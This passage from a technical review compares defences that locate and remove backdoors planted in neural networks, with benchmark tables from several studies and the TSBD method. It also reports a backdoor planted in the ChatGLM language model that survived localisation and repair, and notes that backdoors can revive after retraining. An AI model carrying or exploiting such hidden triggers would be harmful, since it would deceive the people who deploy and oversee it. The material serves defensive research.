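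UNIT does not fit neatly into the three levels, because it caps each neuron's activation individually but does this for all neurons and does not change the weights. It therefore does not need to find the neurons responsible for the backdoor. An independent test would be useful, since MM-BD, an earlier defence that also caps activations, did poorly when Dunnett and colleagues tested it. Cheng and colleagues also did not report recovery accuracy.

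### How often localisation finds the planted neurons

For most faults nobody knows which neurons are responsible, so there is no way to check whether a localisation method has found the right ones. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BDefects4NN*, avoided this problem by planting backdoors in neurons they chose. They divided the neurons of each network into 55 groups of four sizes: narrow (one or two neurons per layer), small (5% of each layer), middle (10%) and large (20%). Then they planted a backdoor in one group at a time, using four attacks, four architectures and three datasets.

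That makes 2,640 combinations. Xiao and colleagues kept the 1,654 networks in which switching off the planted neurons lowered the backdoor success rate by more than 50 points. In these networks, switching them off lowered the backdoor success rate by an average of 88.8 points and clean accuracy by an average of 10.1 points.

The labels are good but incomplete, because three of the four attacks also retrained the final classifier, whose weights have no label. Researchers also cannot use the database to measure how concentrated a backdoor is when an attacker trains the whole network, because Xiao and colleagues confined each backdoor to a group and discarded the cases where the group mattered little.

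They scored six localisation methods by

score = (share of the backdoor's effect due to the planted neurons found) × (number planted) / (number planted or named)

If a method selects ten neurons and five are among ten equally important planted ones, it scores 0.5 × 10 / 15, or 33%. The table averages the CIFAR-10 scores over the four architectures. The study had no random control, so the last row gives the expected score for selecting neurons at random, calculated from the group sizes.

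| Method | What it treats as suspicious | Narrow | Small | Middle | Large | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | Strong response to small input changes | 81.8% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 18.8% | 6 seconds |
| ANP | Sensitivity to disturbed weights | 34.3% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 34.2% | 6 minutes |
| SLICER | Small contribution to clean predictions | 4.6% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.7% | 41 minutes |
| deepmufl | Results of tests on mutated networks | 4.4% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 13.6% | 6.3 hours |
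| Neural Cleanse | Extra activity on a reconstructed trigger | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 12 minutes |
| Fine-pruning | Low activity on clean images | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 10 seconds |
| Random choice | – | under 2% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% | – |

The overall average is 17.64%, equivalent to finding about three in ten of the planted neurons if all are equally important. Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning had little chance of a high score because they examine only the layer before the last. But Xiao and colleagues gave the other four methods the number of neurons to identify in each layer, which a real defender would not know.

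CLP is excellent when a backdoor occupies one or two neurons per layer, but not much better than chance when it occupies a fifth of the neurons in each layer. On a MobileNetV2 network, its score for large groups of neurons was 7.2%, below chance. ANP's scores vary less. Scores were also about twice as high on VGG networks as on ResNets, perhaps because ResNets have connections that skip layers.

Xiao and colleagues then repaired the neurons each method had identified, by pruning them or by fine-tuning only those neurons on 5% of the clean training images. On average, pruning lowered the backdoor success rate by 39.5 points and accuracy by 15.3, while fine-tuning lowered them by 41.5 and 10.5. The next table compares the two best methods with perfect localisation, which means repairing exactly the labelled neurons. Each cell gives the fall in the backdoor success rate in points, with the loss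 of accuracy in brackets. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| Neurons and repair | Narrow | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled neurons, pruned | 95.3 (0.0) | 83.9 (13.4) | 90.9 (24.2) | 94.8 (45.8) |
| ANP's choice, pruned | 80.3 (9.4) | 92.9 (4.8) | 89.1 (15.0) | 78.2 (35.1) |
| CLP's choice, pruned | 94.9 (0.4) | 79.4 (16.6) | 59.4 (45.7) | 27.2 (54.0) |
| Labelled neurons, fine-tuned | 93.2 (−1.2) | 94.7 (−1.1) | 94.8 (−1.3) | 90.2 (−2.3) |
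| ANP's choice, fine-tuned | 73.6 (3.3) | 93.2 (−1.3) | 94.4 (−2.1) | 81.1 (−2.8) |
| CLP's choice, fine-tuned | 92.6 (−1.1) | 93.3 (−0.8) | 92.1 (−1.4) | 83.2 (−2.0) |

Fine-tuning is a better repair than pruning when a backdoor occupies more than a few neurons. Pruning the right neurons in a large group lowered accuracy by 46 points, while fine-tuning the same neurons did not lower it at all.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that accurate localisation improves repair. This holds when good localisation methods are compared with bad ones, since fine-tuning the neurons that fine-pruning identified achieved almost nothing. The link is weak among the better methods. For middle-sized groups, CLP scored only 27.5% on localisation, yet fine-tuning the neurons it identified worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the labelled ones. For small groups, pruning the neurons ANP selected removed more of the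 backdoor than pruning the labelled neurons did, and reduced accuracy less. Similarly, RepTran and the modified Arachne corrected the same errors by changing largely different weights.

The study does not compare localised repair with fine-tuning the whole network on the same images, so an engineer cannot tell from it whether localisation was worth the effort.

Backdoors look harder to remove from larger systems. Xiao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a tenth of the neurons in each attention layer of ChatGLM, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Of their six methods for identifying backdoor neurons, they could apply only the one from fine-pruning, which scored 0.26%. Pruning the neurons it identified left the backdoor success rate at 99.63%, and fine-tuning them made the model unable to do the task.

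### Sixteen defences under one setup

Dunnett and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 122,236 experiments. They tested 16 defences against eight attacks on three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet) and four architectures, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data poisoned. They gave each defence 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and drew those images at random ten times.

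The study divides the defences into pruning and fine-tuning. The table instead groups them by which weights may change, as with the other methods here. The study presents its results mainly as plots, so the last column describes medians in words.

| Level | Defences | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, FT-SAM, SAU, NAD, PBE, FST, i-BAU | FT-SAM and SAU removed more of the backdoor than plain fine-tuning and recovered more triggered images, but lost more accuracy |
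| Layer | NPD, which adds a small filtering layer | Close to fine-pruning |
| Neuron | ANP, BNP, CLP, AWM, RNP, Neural Cleanse | ANP, BNP and CLP close to fine-pruning, the others worse at removing backdoors |
| None of the three | MM-BD, which caps activations | Left a high backdoor success rate |

The regrouping moves fine-pruning, which Dunnett and colleagues use as their pruning baseline, to the model level. Fine-pruning removes filters that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network, so every remaining weight may change. Under this grouping, no neuron-level defence improved on the median result of fine-pruning, which dates from 2018.

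Medians hide a great deal here, because most defences worked in some settings and failed in others. The ranking depends on several conditions:

- **Clean images.** With fewer of them, FT-SAM, NAD and PBE lost much more accuracy. ANP and BNP kept theirs, although ANP left more of the backdoor in place. Neuron-level repair therefore looks better when data are scarce.
- **Dataset.** ANP, NPD, FT-SAM and SAU all left higher backdoor success rates as the number of classes grew.
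- **Architecture.** CLP lost much more accuracy on EfficientNet, and ANP and NPD removed less of the backdoor on MobileNet. SAU gave about the same results on all four architectures.
- **Attack.** BNP did well against an attack called BPP and worse than any other defence against Blended. Blended and SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, were the hardest to remove.
- **Share of poisoned data.** This mattered less than the other conditions for most defences. FT-SAM was an exception.

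Lin and colleagues publish exact figures, so their results can be averaged by level. They used a ResNet-18 variant and poisoned 10% of the data. The model-level row covers fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse and i-BAU. Neural Cleanse is in this row because Lin and colleagues describe it as unlearning a reconstructed trigger, although Dunnett and colleagues describe a version that prunes.

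| Defences | CIFAR-10, backdoor success | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Tiny ImageNet, backdoor success | Tiny ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.3% | 99.2% | 56.2% |
| Five model-level | 33.4% | 90.9% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| ANP, CLP and RNP (neuron-level) | 47.9% | 89.8% | 42.1% | 47.1% |
| ANP and CLP only | 57.3% | 90.2% | 63.1% | 54.5% |

Model-level defences lead on CIFAR-10. Neuron-level defences lead on Tiny ImageNet only because of RNP, which cut the backdoor success rate to 0.02% but also reduced accuracy from 56% to 32%. Few people would deploy a network that inaccurate. The ranking of individual methods also changes between datasets. Of the eight methods, i-BAU had the lowest backdoor success rate on CIFAR-10, at 17.4%, and the highest on Tiny ImageNet, at 86.2%.

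### The same defence in two studies

Lin and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both tested six of the same defences against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, with similar networks and 5% of the training data, but got very different results. The table gives backdoor success rates, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

| Defence | Lin and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
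| Fine-tuning | 96.1% (0.7) | 7.3% (3.9) |
| Fine-pruning | 99.3% (0.3) | 2.0% (3.2) |
| NAD | 97.7% (1.3) | 3.3% (3.0) |
| Neural Cleanse | 99.9% (0.0) | 1.5% (2.7) |
| i-BAU | 50.5% (6.5) | 3.6% (3.2) |
| ANP | 84.9% (0.5) | 16.8% (3.6) |

One possible explanation is that Cheng and colleagues applied most of the defences more aggressively, since their models lost about three points of accuracy while those of Lin and colleagues lost one or less. The version of the attack that Cheng and colleagues used may also have been easier to remove. Neural Cleanse left both figures unchanged in the first study, probably because it failed to detect the backdoor and so did nothing.

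Either way, the settings changed the result for fine-tuning by almost 89 points, far more than any difference between levels in the tables above. A claim that one defence beats another on Blended means little without the accuracy each lost. The amount of clean data also matters. Five per cent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, while Dunnett and colleagues allowed at most 1,000, which makes their test harder for methods that retrain.

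### Whether removed backdoors return

Lin and colleagues' own defence, TSBD, combines repair at the neuron and model levels. It first trains a copy of the network to fail on clean images and records which neurons' weights change most. In their experiments, these were largely the neurons that also changed when the network unlearned triggered images, so the defender can find them without knowing the trigger. TSBD then sets the most-changed weights in those neurons to zero and fine-tunes the whole network to restore accuracy. The fine-tuning also gives a small test of whether further training revives a backdoor.

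| Attack | Success rate after zeroing | After ordinary fine-tuning | After TSBD's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.00% | 1.69% | 1.37% |
| Blended | 0.00% | 6.39% | 2.61% |
| LF | 0.00% | 5.57% | 2.64% |
| SSBA | 0.00% | 7.60% | 1.66% |

Ordinary fine-tuning used only clean images, yet the backdoor success rate rose in all four cases. Some of the rise is harmless, because a ten-class network that is 91% accurate assigns about 1% of images to any given wrong class by ordinary error. The BadNets result is close to that rate. The rates of 6% to 8% for Blended and SSBA are well above it, which suggests that part of the backdoor survived in weights that the zeroing missed.

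TSBD's fine-tuning penalizes large gradients because Lin and colleagues found that neurons in backdoored networks have larger gradients than those in clean ones. With the penalty, backdoor success rates stayed below 3% and accuracy recovered as well as it did without the penalty. After TSBD, the backdoor success rate averaged 2.2% over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% over seven on Tiny ImageNet, although the method worked less well when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

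In BDefects4NN's tests on VGG-13 networks with narrow backdoors, pruning the neurons that Neural Cleanse identified in the second-to-last layer lowered the backdoor success rate by 85 points, while fine-tuning the same neurons lowered it by less than 2. Pruning cut the backdoor's path to the output but left the planted neurons in earlier layers. Xiao and colleagues warn that these can become dangerous again if someone reuses part of the network, so anyone who retrains or reuses a repaired network should test it for backdoors again.
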